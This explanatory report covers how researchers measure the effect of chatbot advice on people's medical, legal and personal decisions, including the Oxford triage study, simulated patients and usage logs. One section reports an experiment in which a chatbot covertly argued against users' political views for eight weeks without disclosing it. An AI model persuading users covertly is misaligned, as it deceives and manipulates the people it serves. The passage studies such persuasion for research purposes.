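# Measuring how language models change people's decisions in medicine, law and counselling

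## What a naturalistic study of AI advice is

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them. Many people now ask a chatbot what to do about a symptom, a lawsuit or a marriage, and doctors and judges use the same models at work. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which one in four US adults used AI tools for health advice. About six in ten of them did so to read up and gather their thoughts before seeing a clinician.

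A naturalistic study of AI advice examines people making real decisions of their own, in the setting where they would make them anyway, to find out what the model changed. Most testing examines only the model. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that most safety evaluations score single replies to prompts that researchers wrote. A scorer can find manipulative wording in a reply this way, but cannot tell whether it influenced anyone.

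### Six links from a question to its outcome

In an invented example, a 54-year-old woman has felt tightness in her chest on the stairs for two weeks. She has a doctor's appointment in nine days, and one evening she asks a chatbot whether she can wait for it. Six things then happen in order.

1. **What she tells the model.** She describes the stairs and leaves out that the tightness came once while she was sitting down.
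2. **What it answers.** It advises her to see a doctor within a day or two, and to call an ambulance if the tightness comes on at rest.
3. **What she understands.** She takes away "a day or two" and skims past the line about rest, which is the line that applies to her.
4. **What she intends.** She means to ring the surgery in the morning.
5. **What she does.** The morning is busy, and she keeps the appointment she already had.
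6. **What results.** She may have a heart attack in the meantime, or her doctor may find a narrowed artery in time, or the whole thing may turn out to be a strained muscle.

The model's answer was good for the case she described, but it didn't help her. The same steps apply to a tenant with an eviction notice or a man deciding whether to leave his wife. Researchers can measure any step, but a good result at one is weak evidence of a good result at the next.

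Many studies assess a model's answers without measuring what people do with them. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 replies from four chatbots to 222 questions and found between 5 and 13 percent of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Newer models have since replaced those four, but the more lasting limit is that no patient in the study read an answer and acted on it. Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same clinical facts in the voice of a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many of the models answered clinicians much as a colleague would, but gave lay people hedged, simplified advice.

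How good an answer is also differs from how helped a person feels. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, people prepared for an upcoming medical visit by talking to a chatbot. Clinicians rated a sample of the conversations, and the patients rated how prepared they felt. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two sets of ratings. This is only weak evidence that the ratings are unrelated, because the clinicians rated more than nine in ten of the conversations as safe, which left little variation to correlate, and the test looked only for correlations stronger than 0.3. Still, the result means that one rating can't be used in place of the other. Patients can also feel prepared without understanding, and the survey did not check what they had understood.

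People often fail to do what they intend, and psychologists have measured this gap many times. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that when experimenters produce a medium-to-large change in people's intentions, a small-to-medium change in their behavior follows. A Hong Kong study of vaccination, *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, cites an estimate that about 47 percent of people who intend to act fail to do so. Self-reports hide part of the gap. In the reviews that Conner and Norman draw on, intention and a sense of control together explained 26 percent of the variation in self-reported exercise but only 12 percent of the variation in objectively measured exercise. Some AI studies measure stated preferences and actions separately. For its health questions, *Evaluating Language Models for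 Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists a change in the participant's stated preference and the purchase of a supplement as separate outcomes.

The last link, the outcome, is the one people care about and the hardest to measure. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that outcomes a researcher can easily trace to the model tend to matter less, while an outcome such as death has many other causes. Outcomes also take time to appear. Two weeks after the conversations, Tan and colleagues had follow-up responses for only 59 cases in which the patient had since seen a clinician, too few to learn much about the visits.

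Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose that a model answers 95 of 100 people correctly, that 80 percent of those 95 understand the answer and intend to follow it, and that 53 percent of those who intend to follow it do so. (Only the last figure is based on data. It is 100 minus the Hong Kong study's 47 percent.) About 40 of the 100 people then act on good advice, although a test of the answers alone would give a score of 95. Errors can also cancel, because a person who ignores a bad answer is not harmed by it. So we cannot infer even the direction of the overall effect from a single link.

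### From exam questions to real decisions

Studies of AI advice differ in how much of the situation is real. In *Field Experiments*, Harrison and List (2004) proposed six things to check in economics experiments: the participants, the information they bring, the goods, the task, the stakes and the surroundings. The table applies similar checks to types of AI advice study, ordered from least to most natural.

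| Type of study | What is real | What is invented | Links it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model's answer | The case and its wording; no user takes part | 2 |
| Simulated users | The model's side of a conversation | The user, whom a second model plays | 2, with an imitation of 1 |
| Short scenarios answered by people | The people, and how they type and read | The problem, and so the stakes | 1 to 3, and what people say they would do |
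| Participants' own problems in an arranged session | The people, their problems and the stakes | The occasion: researchers pick the tool and the time | 1 to 4, and 5 and 6 with follow-up |
| Field experiments | The people, problems, stakes and setting | Who gets access, which chance decides | 5 and 6, and the rest with chat logs and surveys |
| Records of real decisions | Everything | Nothing | Whatever somebody happened to record |

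Evaluations usually start with multiple-choice medical exam questions. McKinney and colleagues accept these as an early signal but note a growing view that they measure factual recall more than practical usefulness. Having a second model play the patient adds a conversation, but an easier one than a real patient would provide. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style, and rarely as frustrated or vague as real users, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. A simulated version of the woman with the tight chest would probably have mentioned the episode at rest.

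Studies in which real people work on an invented case, such as a University of Oxford study of medical scenarios, capture clumsy typing and skimmed last lines, but the participants have nothing to lose. Economists have some evidence of how much that matters. Levitt and List (2008), in *Field Experiments in Economics*, describe auctions of baseball cards in which hypothetical bids were on average about three times as high as bids that people had to pay. They also describe a laboratory experiment in which people who had never given to certain charities gave them 75 percent of the money they had received for the experiment. Knowing that researchers were watching probably contributed to the second result, and participants in many studies with real stakes also know they are being watched.

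Calling a study a "field" study does not determine which row of the table it belongs in. The *ARIA Program Companion Document*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes field testing as examining the good and bad impacts that may arise under regular use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports on the programme's pilot, whose three scenarios were about television spoilers, meal plans and finding a route. In this report's terms, those are short, low-stakes scenarios.

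An arranged session starts from problems the participants already have. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults with urgent care appointments chat beforehand with AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history and suggests possible diagnoses. The patients had real symptoms and saw real doctors afterwards, but a safety supervisor watched every conversation as it happened, unlike when people use a chatbot at home. Since every patient used AMIE, the study could show that such conversations are feasible and that patients liked them, but not what effect they had.

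In a field experiment, researchers control only access to the AI. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which outpatients at a Chinese hospital received a chatbot link before their appointment. When researchers study existing records, they control nothing.

The table's rows suit different questions, so their order is not a ranking. As studies become more natural, they tend to record less about the middle of the chain. A hospital's records contain the prescription and the return visit, but not what the patient thought the chatbot had told her. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related point about logs of real conversations, which are unmatched for realism and scale but often proprietary and poor at establishing cause. A researcher may well learn more from scenarios about why people misread answers, but would need the kinds of study in the lower rows to find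 out whether the misreading changes anybody's treatment.

### The counterfactual, and why chance should decide

Suppose the woman had rung the surgery after all, and her doctor had found the narrowed artery. The chatbot would not necessarily deserve the credit, because she might have rung anyway after a web search or a talk with her sister. The *counterfactual* is what she would have done without the model, and the model's effect is the difference between that and what she did. Nobody can observe both, because she cannot ask the chatbot and also not ask it on the same evening.

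Researchers therefore use a control group of people who did not get the advice to estimate what would have happened without it. Levitt and List describe Louis Pasteur's public trial of an anthrax vaccine, in which 25 vaccinated sheep and 25 unvaccinated ones received a lethal dose of anthrax. Two days later, all the unvaccinated sheep were dead and all the vaccinated ones were well. Results are rarely this clear. Most people with a tight chest will be fine whatever they do, but some will not, so an effect of advice shows up only as a difference between the averages of two groups.

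The meaning of a result also depends on what the control group gets. Tan and colleagues gave one group a plain chatbot and the others the same model with instructions to lead patients through a structured preparation. Of the patients with the structured version, 73.8 percent felt prepared, compared with 57.0 percent of those with the plain one. The difference is an estimate of what the structure adds. No group prepared without a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether chatting with a model works better than writing a list by hand.

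Comparing people who used a chatbot with people who did not is misleading, because people choose whether to use one, and their reasons are often related to the outcome. The invented example below has 2,000 people and a chatbot that has no effect. Half of the people are in good health, and 5 percent of them will need emergency care within the month. The other half are in poor health, and 25 percent of them will need it. In the first two rows, people choose whether to use the chatbot, and most of the healthier people choose it. In the last two rows, a coin toss decides for each of the same 2,000 people.

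| Group | In good health | In poor health | Needed emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot | 800 | 200 | 40 + 50 = 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
| Did without it | 200 | 800 | 10 + 200 = 210 of 1,000 (21%) |
| Coin gave access | 500 | 500 | 25 + 125 = 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Coin gave no access | 500 | 500 | 25 + 125 = 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

Among people who chose for themselves whether to use it, a useless chatbot appears to cut emergencies by more than half because of *self-selection*. Self-selection can also make a helpful chatbot look dangerous, if worried and sicker people are the ones who ask. A researcher who had recorded everyone's health could compare people with similar health within each column, but people also differ in caution, spare time and trust in doctors, and no record includes all of that.

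A study at the University of Illinois produced results much like those in the table. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif randomly selected 3,300 of 4,834 employees and offered them health screenings, classes and rewards. Before the programme began, the employees who later took part were already spending $1,384 a year less on medical care than those who did not. When the researchers compared participants with non-participants afterwards, they found savings like those in earlier studies, and adjusting for a long list of personal characteristics did not remove the bias. They found no significant effect on spending when they compared the randomly assigned groups, and this estimate was precise enough to rule out the savings from the other comparison. Chatbot users also differ from non-users. In the Chinese hospital, Chen and colleagues found that younger patients,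 men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot on offer.

Random assignment works because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's health, caution or trust. In large groups such differences even out, including the ones nobody thought to measure. Chance can still leave considerable imbalance in small groups.

Randomisation protects the comparison only if everyone is analysed in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the model. Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people but analysed only the 802 who had a proper health conversation. Those 802 had selected themselves within each group, and the remaining groups differed somewhat. 35 percent of conversations with the structured version were about a specialist visit, compared with 23 percent with the plain one. It is harder to prevent people in a control group from looking for a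 substitute, which for a chatbot is another chatbot, often free and already on their phone. Levitt and List warn that such substitution can make an effect look much smaller than it is.

### Deciding for oneself and deciding about others

Two groups of people take advice from models, and the six links work differently for each. A member of the public usually decides about her own body, tenancy or marriage, and lives with the result. She often can't check the answer. McKinney and colleagues note that consumer health applications commonly have no clinician involved, and that criteria from acute care transfer poorly to them.

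A doctor or judge who uses a model can catch some of its mistakes and has to answer for the decision. In these cases, the first five links involve the professional, and the sixth involves someone else, such as a patient or defendant, who may never learn that a model was used. Researchers have to follow both people. They also have to count them separately, because clinical trials of these tools assign the model to clinicians or whole institutions, and a trial with thousands of patients may include only a few dozen decision-makers.

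Findings about doctors can't be assumed to apply to patients, even when both groups use the same model. The two groups may interpret the same answer differently, and the models in *Curbside Chatbots* often gave them different answers to the same facts. Relatives decide about somebody else, as doctors do, but like patients they usually lack the training to tell when the model is wrong.

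## Why test scores and short scenarios do not predict real decisions

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment with 1,298 UK adults to measure how far people's decisions fall short of a model's own answers.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each one until all three agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers pooled their lists into an answer key. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as the patient's degree in electrical engineering,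 so that participants had to work out what mattered.

Participants read up to two scenarios each and answered as if the symptoms were their own. They chose a course of action and named the conditions that had led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot at least once per scenario, and each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and both questions directly to the models to measure how well they performed alone.

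| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chat with a participant mentions one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

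On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the chatbot users named one, that means a little under half of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Across all groups, 43 percent of these choices were right, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

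In their public summary, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with language models. This fits the results for naming conditions but not for deciding where to seek care, which matters more to a patient's safety. Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

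### Where the help disappeared

The first three rows of the table follow the same cases from question to decision. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. In conversation with a participant, that fell to about 69 percent, a drop of about 26 points that arose in the first two steps, what the person tells the model and what it answers. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the chat and what the participant wrote down. The ranking of the models also changed. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, though the differences between the models in conversation are within the margin of error.

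Part of this drop comes from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the key, which favours long lists. An average of 2.21 conditions came up in each chat, but participants wrote down only 1.33, so they had fewer chances to score a match. A fairer measure is the share of named conditions that were correct, which was 34.0 percent in the chats and 38.7 percent in the final answers. Participants were therefore only slightly better at picking from the model's suggestions than if they had picked at random. List length cannot affect the scores for the course of action, because models and people both chose one option out of five. On those scores, the gap between the models alone and their users was at least 12 points, much less than the 60 points for conditions.

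The researchers also read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these participants supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In two transcripts, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant provided more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. The sample shows what kinds of failure occur, but it is too small to show how common each kind is.

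Much of the press coverage focused on two conversations with GPT-4o about the brain haemorrhage. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a participant who wrote, "I have a terrible headache and my neck is stiff", and added that light hurt. The model suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes the other participant, who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever". The model advised emergency care. Bean and colleagues present the pair as inconsistent answers to very similar messages. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the detail a doctor would listen for, and the model did not ask the first participant how the headache had started. The first two links both failed in that conversation, but a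 count of wrong answers would include only the model's error.

If people leave things out, a model that asks more questions should do better. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people with real symptoms. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 participants described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned agents built on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four were set up to draw out more information. The researchers checked whether each agent's five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a clinician. All four agents that sought more information were more accurate than the user-led one, with accuracy about 28 percent higher on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between agents that worked through the standard questions medical students learn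 and those that chose their own.

This supports the Oxford team's explanation of the first loss, although only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis to check the agent's list against. The study did not measure the second, larger loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the list and not what people understood from it or did in response.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

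Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions, that involved conditions in the study's answer key. They compared each model's exam accuracy on a topic with the success of the participants who had used that model on the matching scenario. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons and, more importantly, was largely uncorrelated with how the participants did. On several topics, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right. Some of the scatter is probably noise, since tinnitus, for example, had only six exam questions, but a useful predictor should have shown some pattern across 30 combinations of model and scenario.

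An exam question leaves out the first and third links. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first omission the preformulation gap. Before the model receives the case, the exam writer has turned a patient's vague complaint into a clear description by picking the relevant symptoms, dating them and putting them in order. The third link is missing because a program marks the model's reply, and it won't miss the right answer in the middle of a paragraph as a person might.

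Exam scores are also now so high that they barely separate the leading models. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored highest on US licensing questions in a recent *Nature Medicine* study, with 97.4 percent, but GPT led in open-ended medical conversations, with 88.0 percent to Gemini's 79.3. So the choice of test can change which model looks best, even before any patient takes part.

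Simulated patients add the conversation that test questions leave out, but they do not reproduce how real people decide. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, told to use lay language and invent no symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3 percent, both well above the results for real participants. Their choices also varied far too little: in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one, whereas real people given the same case disagreed.

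The simulated patients' average score was too high, and their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people found hard. The researchers fitted a line relating the two groups' scores on each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people also did 10 points better, on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Like the customer-service simulators, the simulated patients were probably too cooperative, and so skipped the steps where real people had trouble. The test covered only one simulator with one set of instructions. A simulator that imitated real people's omissions might predict better, but its makers would need data from real people to check this.

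### Objections to the Oxford study itself

The Oxford participants were paid £2.25 each to play a role and had nothing at stake. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out urgency and stress, and say they used invented cases to limit the risk to participants.

Participants were acting as patients, which affects the study's two main comparisons differently. They were assigned at random, so all four groups probably included some who were bored or careless. Their carelessness would make the groups' results more alike, but it would not make the chatbot groups do worse than the control group. It could, however, widen the gap between people and the model alone, because people may skim a scenario to finish sooner and a model does not. Some of the gap between 95 and 34 percent may therefore come from participants' lack of effort, and real patients might do better.

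Real patients might also do worse. Participants had a page on which doctors had written down everything relevant, while a real patient has to notice it first. But if the chatbot asks whether the pain gets worse after meals, a real patient can often answer, while a participant can only search the page. Nobody knows how these differences balance out. The study also made participants use a chatbot, when some might otherwise have gone straight to a website they trusted. Its last measurement was a choice on a form, so it measured intention, the fourth link, but did not measure who would have gone to A&E.

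Critics have also pointed out that the models were old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models have since been superseded several times. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could do, but doubt that higher test scores will necessarily help users. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the study's authors, a GP, replies that studies of patient triage with newer systems suggest that the same problems remain. (Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care.)

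The newer triage tests only weakly support that reply, because many of them involve no patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 versions of 30 cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* and asked OpenAI's health chatbot to sort them into four levels of urgency. They reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6 percent of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this figure comes from four written cases, each in 16 variants, and that the chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D and was not allowed to ask questions.

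Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six leading models of early 2026. With the original instructions, 81.8 percent of the models' answers were within the acceptable range. When the cases were in a patient's words, the figure was 78.7 percent for free-text answers and 84.4 percent when the models answered with a letter. Results on single cases changed much more than these averages did. In a separate experiment with an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

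On the four emergencies behind the original headline, the format had the opposite effect. The models underestimated the urgency in 17 percent of answers under the original instructions and in 50 percent when they answered a patient's message in free text. In all of the free-text failures, the models recommended seeing someone the same day, which counted as one level too low. In 60 percent of the free-text answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report, so its safety depends on whether the patient does so. The woman with the tight chest received such conditional advice and skimmed past the condition. A test without patients cannot measure whether they notice the condition and check it, so the newer results neither confirm nor refute the Oxford finding about users. They do show that a model's score can depend heavily on the answer format even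 when the model is tested alone.

Newer models still make mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors, mostly in acute and high-risk cases.

The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford design is a trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China. According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, the trial aimed to enrol 6,360 people, used 48 scenarios, and compared the DeepSeek chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Participants answered once without help and again after using their tool, so the researchers can tell who changed their mind and in which direction, which was not possible in the Oxford study. The trial finished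 in July 2025, but the entry lists no results, and DeepSeek's models of that time are now old too. We still don't know whether people would get more out of a late-2026 model than the Oxford participants got out of GPT-4o. A repeat would also have a problem with its control group, because people using a search engine today would often read a language model's advice in AI summaries, which were still uncommon in search results in autumn 2024.

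### When a short study overstates an effect

In the Oxford study, tests without people made the chatbots look more helpful than they were. Short studies with people can also exaggerate a model's effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a typical short persuasion experiment with something closer to everyday use, in the same pool of participants.

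Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment and were randomly divided into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when there was a natural opening in the conversation, and without saying that it was trying to persuade. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, as part of a survey, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the participant's view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

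The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal for $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 after the open conversation. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero.

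It would be a mistake to read this as a comparison of eight weeks with one conversation, because the two conditions differed in much more than length:

- **Exposure.** Everyone who had the open conversation heard the argument. In the covert group, four in ten never did, and the subject came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations.
- **Amount of argument.** The sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.
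- **Attention.** In the open conversation, basic income was the topic. In the covert ones it was an aside while the user was trying to get something else done.
- **Timing.** The researchers measured opinion immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert remark.
- **Openness.** Participants noticed the open attempt at once and rated that chatbot as far more intent on persuading them. Some may have given the answer that they thought the researchers wanted.

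By a rough estimate, low exposure explains only part of why the covert remarks had a smaller effect than the open conversation. Among those who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If a covert remark had worked as well as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. The actual effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. Velez and colleagues divide 0.034 by 0.51 to estimate an effect of about 0.07 on the people who heard an argument because of the group they were in. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two, and the other differences between the covert remarks and the open conversation together account for a factor of about five. The experiment was not designed to separate the effects of those other differences.

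A side experiment suggests that the chatbot's effect on opinions depends on whether people are paying attention to the subject. Before the main phase, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account of it and others a balanced one. The favourable account shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

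Even the covert condition was more favourable to persuasion than ordinary life. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard an argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen to create more openings.

How much of this carries over to medical or legal advice is uncertain. A scenario study also guarantees a conversation that might not otherwise have happened, so researchers need to multiply its result by the share of people who would really have asked. But a woman who asks a chatbot about her tight chest raises the subject herself, cares about the answer and gives it her full attention. In those respects, her conversation is more like the open one than the covert one. The drop from 21 points to 1 is a reason for caution about studies that create the conversation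 they measure, but researchers should not apply the same discount to every short study.

### What short scenarios do well

Invented cases have a known right answer, which real ones often lack. In the Oxford study, three doctors set the right answers before anyone took part. Breda and colleagues studied real symptoms, so they had to rely on participants to report what a clinician had told them, and fewer than one in ten did. Without a right answer, a researcher can see that a chatbot changed someone's mind but can't tell whether the change was for the better.

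Scenarios are also cheap. The Oxford participants cost £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and the researchers could watch 60 people per model respond to the same haemorrhage scenario. A field study would have to wait a long time for 60 real haemorrhages, and no ethics committee would let researchers give these patients an unproven chatbot to see who called an ambulance. Field studies of emergencies will always have few cases and close supervision, so most of what we learn about how people handle chatbot advice in emergencies will have to come from scenarios.

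Scenarios allow comparisons that real life does not, because everyone gets the same case. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* compared 91 American adults with 15 symptom checkers, an older type of online questionnaire, on the same 45 cases. The adults judged the urgency correctly 60.9 percent of the time and the symptom checkers 58 percent. Researchers can also change one detail of a case and keep the rest the same, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with the patient's race and sex.

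Older scenario studies also provide a baseline for new tools. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, had 5,000 US adults judge a case before and after an internet search. The search slightly improved their diagnoses but made no difference to their judgment of urgency. The Oxford team also found that chatbots did not improve people's choice of where to seek care. Perhaps that choice is hard to improve with any source of information, not just chatbots.

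Basing scenarios on real cases can remove some of their artificiality. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real patients' cases in which someone had misjudged the urgency badly enough for it to be reported to the authorities. The checker got 91 percent of them right. Such cases test a tool on mistakes that have actually happened, but they still only describe the patient in writing.

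### What each kind of test can justify

| Test | What a result can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Rejecting a model that lacks the knowledge | Expecting its users to decide well, or choosing between models that both score near 100 percent |
| Written cases put to a model | Finding dangerous answers and correcting them | Quoting one error rate for everyday use, since the answer format can change it |
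| Simulated users | Catching faults before a person meets them | Estimating how many people will decide correctly |
| Short scenarios with people | Locating misunderstandings, and choosing between two designs of a chatbot | Predicting how many more or fewer patients will go to hospital |
| An arranged persuasive conversation | Showing how far a model can move someone who is paying attention | Predicting how far opinion will move across a population |

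Bean and colleagues propose testing models in scenarios first, then moving those that succeed on to more realistic trials. This is sensible for a product that nobody uses yet, because it keeps unsafe tools away from patients. It works less well for chatbots that millions of people already consult, because researchers would put off studying the real users of chatbots that do badly in scenarios. A poor scenario result is a good reason not to claim that a chatbot helps, but it doesn't establish that people would be better off without it. The Oxford control group had a search engine, time and a clear description of the problem, and somebody awake at night with a new pain may have none of these.

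## Choosing which uses to study

Field studies are slow and expensive, so researchers can run only a few and have to choose which decisions to study. To choose well, they need to know which decisions people ask chatbots to help with, how often they ask, and how much is at stake. They can learn about this from surveys, AI companies' chat logs, and conversations donated by users.

### Surveys

Surveys reach people who don't use chatbots, so they can show what share of a population does. Researchers can also ask what people did with the answers. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers and found that 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Thirty of the 63 said they had followed its advice, and 12 said they had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than those for search engines and health websites. With so few chatbot users, the margin of error on the share who followed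 the advice is about 12 percentage points either way.

Newer surveys find more use but disagree about how much. Gallup found that one in four US adults had used AI for health advice. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports a company survey in which three in five had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months. The wording may explain part of the gap, because "healthcare" also covers bills and insurance. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that more than half of US and UK adults have done so. None of these figures measures decisions, so someone who once asked how to save on groceries counts the same as someone who moved a pension on a chatbot's advice.

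### Company logs

AI companies can count what people type without relying on anyone's memory. OpenAI reports that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. It also reports that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about health in a given week, and that more than 40 million people do so each day. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking among the leading uses of ChatGPT. The company's regularly updated dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 but includes only accounts that individuals manage, so it leaves out what doctors and judges do through an employer's account.

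A count of health messages includes messages from people making decisions and from people who are only curious. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot by what the user wanted. About 41 percent were requests for general information. Nearly one in five were about particular symptoms, test results or conditions, and one in seven of those concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or parent. About 4 percent concerned emotional wellbeing. The true share of personal questions is probably higher than these figures suggest, since someone who asks how a drug works may be about to take it.

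Personal questions about symptoms and emotional health made up a larger share of Copilot's health conversations in the evening and at night, when less help is available. OpenAI similarly reports that seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence, because a clinic that keeps those hours on weekdays is closed for 73 percent of the week. People sleep through some of that time, so the figure may still reflect a preference for evenings, but a smaller one than it suggests.

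Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts only conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. Of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, one per user, about 38,000 (6 percent) were of this kind. Health and wellness made up 27 percent of them, careers 26 percent, relationships 12 percent and personal finance 11 percent. Legal questions were a separate category outside these top four, so they made up at most 11 percent of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7 percent of all conversations.

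Rare questions can still involve serious decisions. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate the stakes of 249,834 Claude conversations, based on whether the user could undo the result, who would see it, and how much damage an error could do. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest of nine domains, with about 24 percent of its conversations in the top tier, while personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked second lowest. The low ranking doesn't show that health decisions matter less, because tasks tended to get lower ratings if they were private and affected only the user, as many decisions about one's own body do, and because a domain's average combines questions about chest pain with questions about meal plans. Researchers therefore need to rate particular decisions rather than whole topics.

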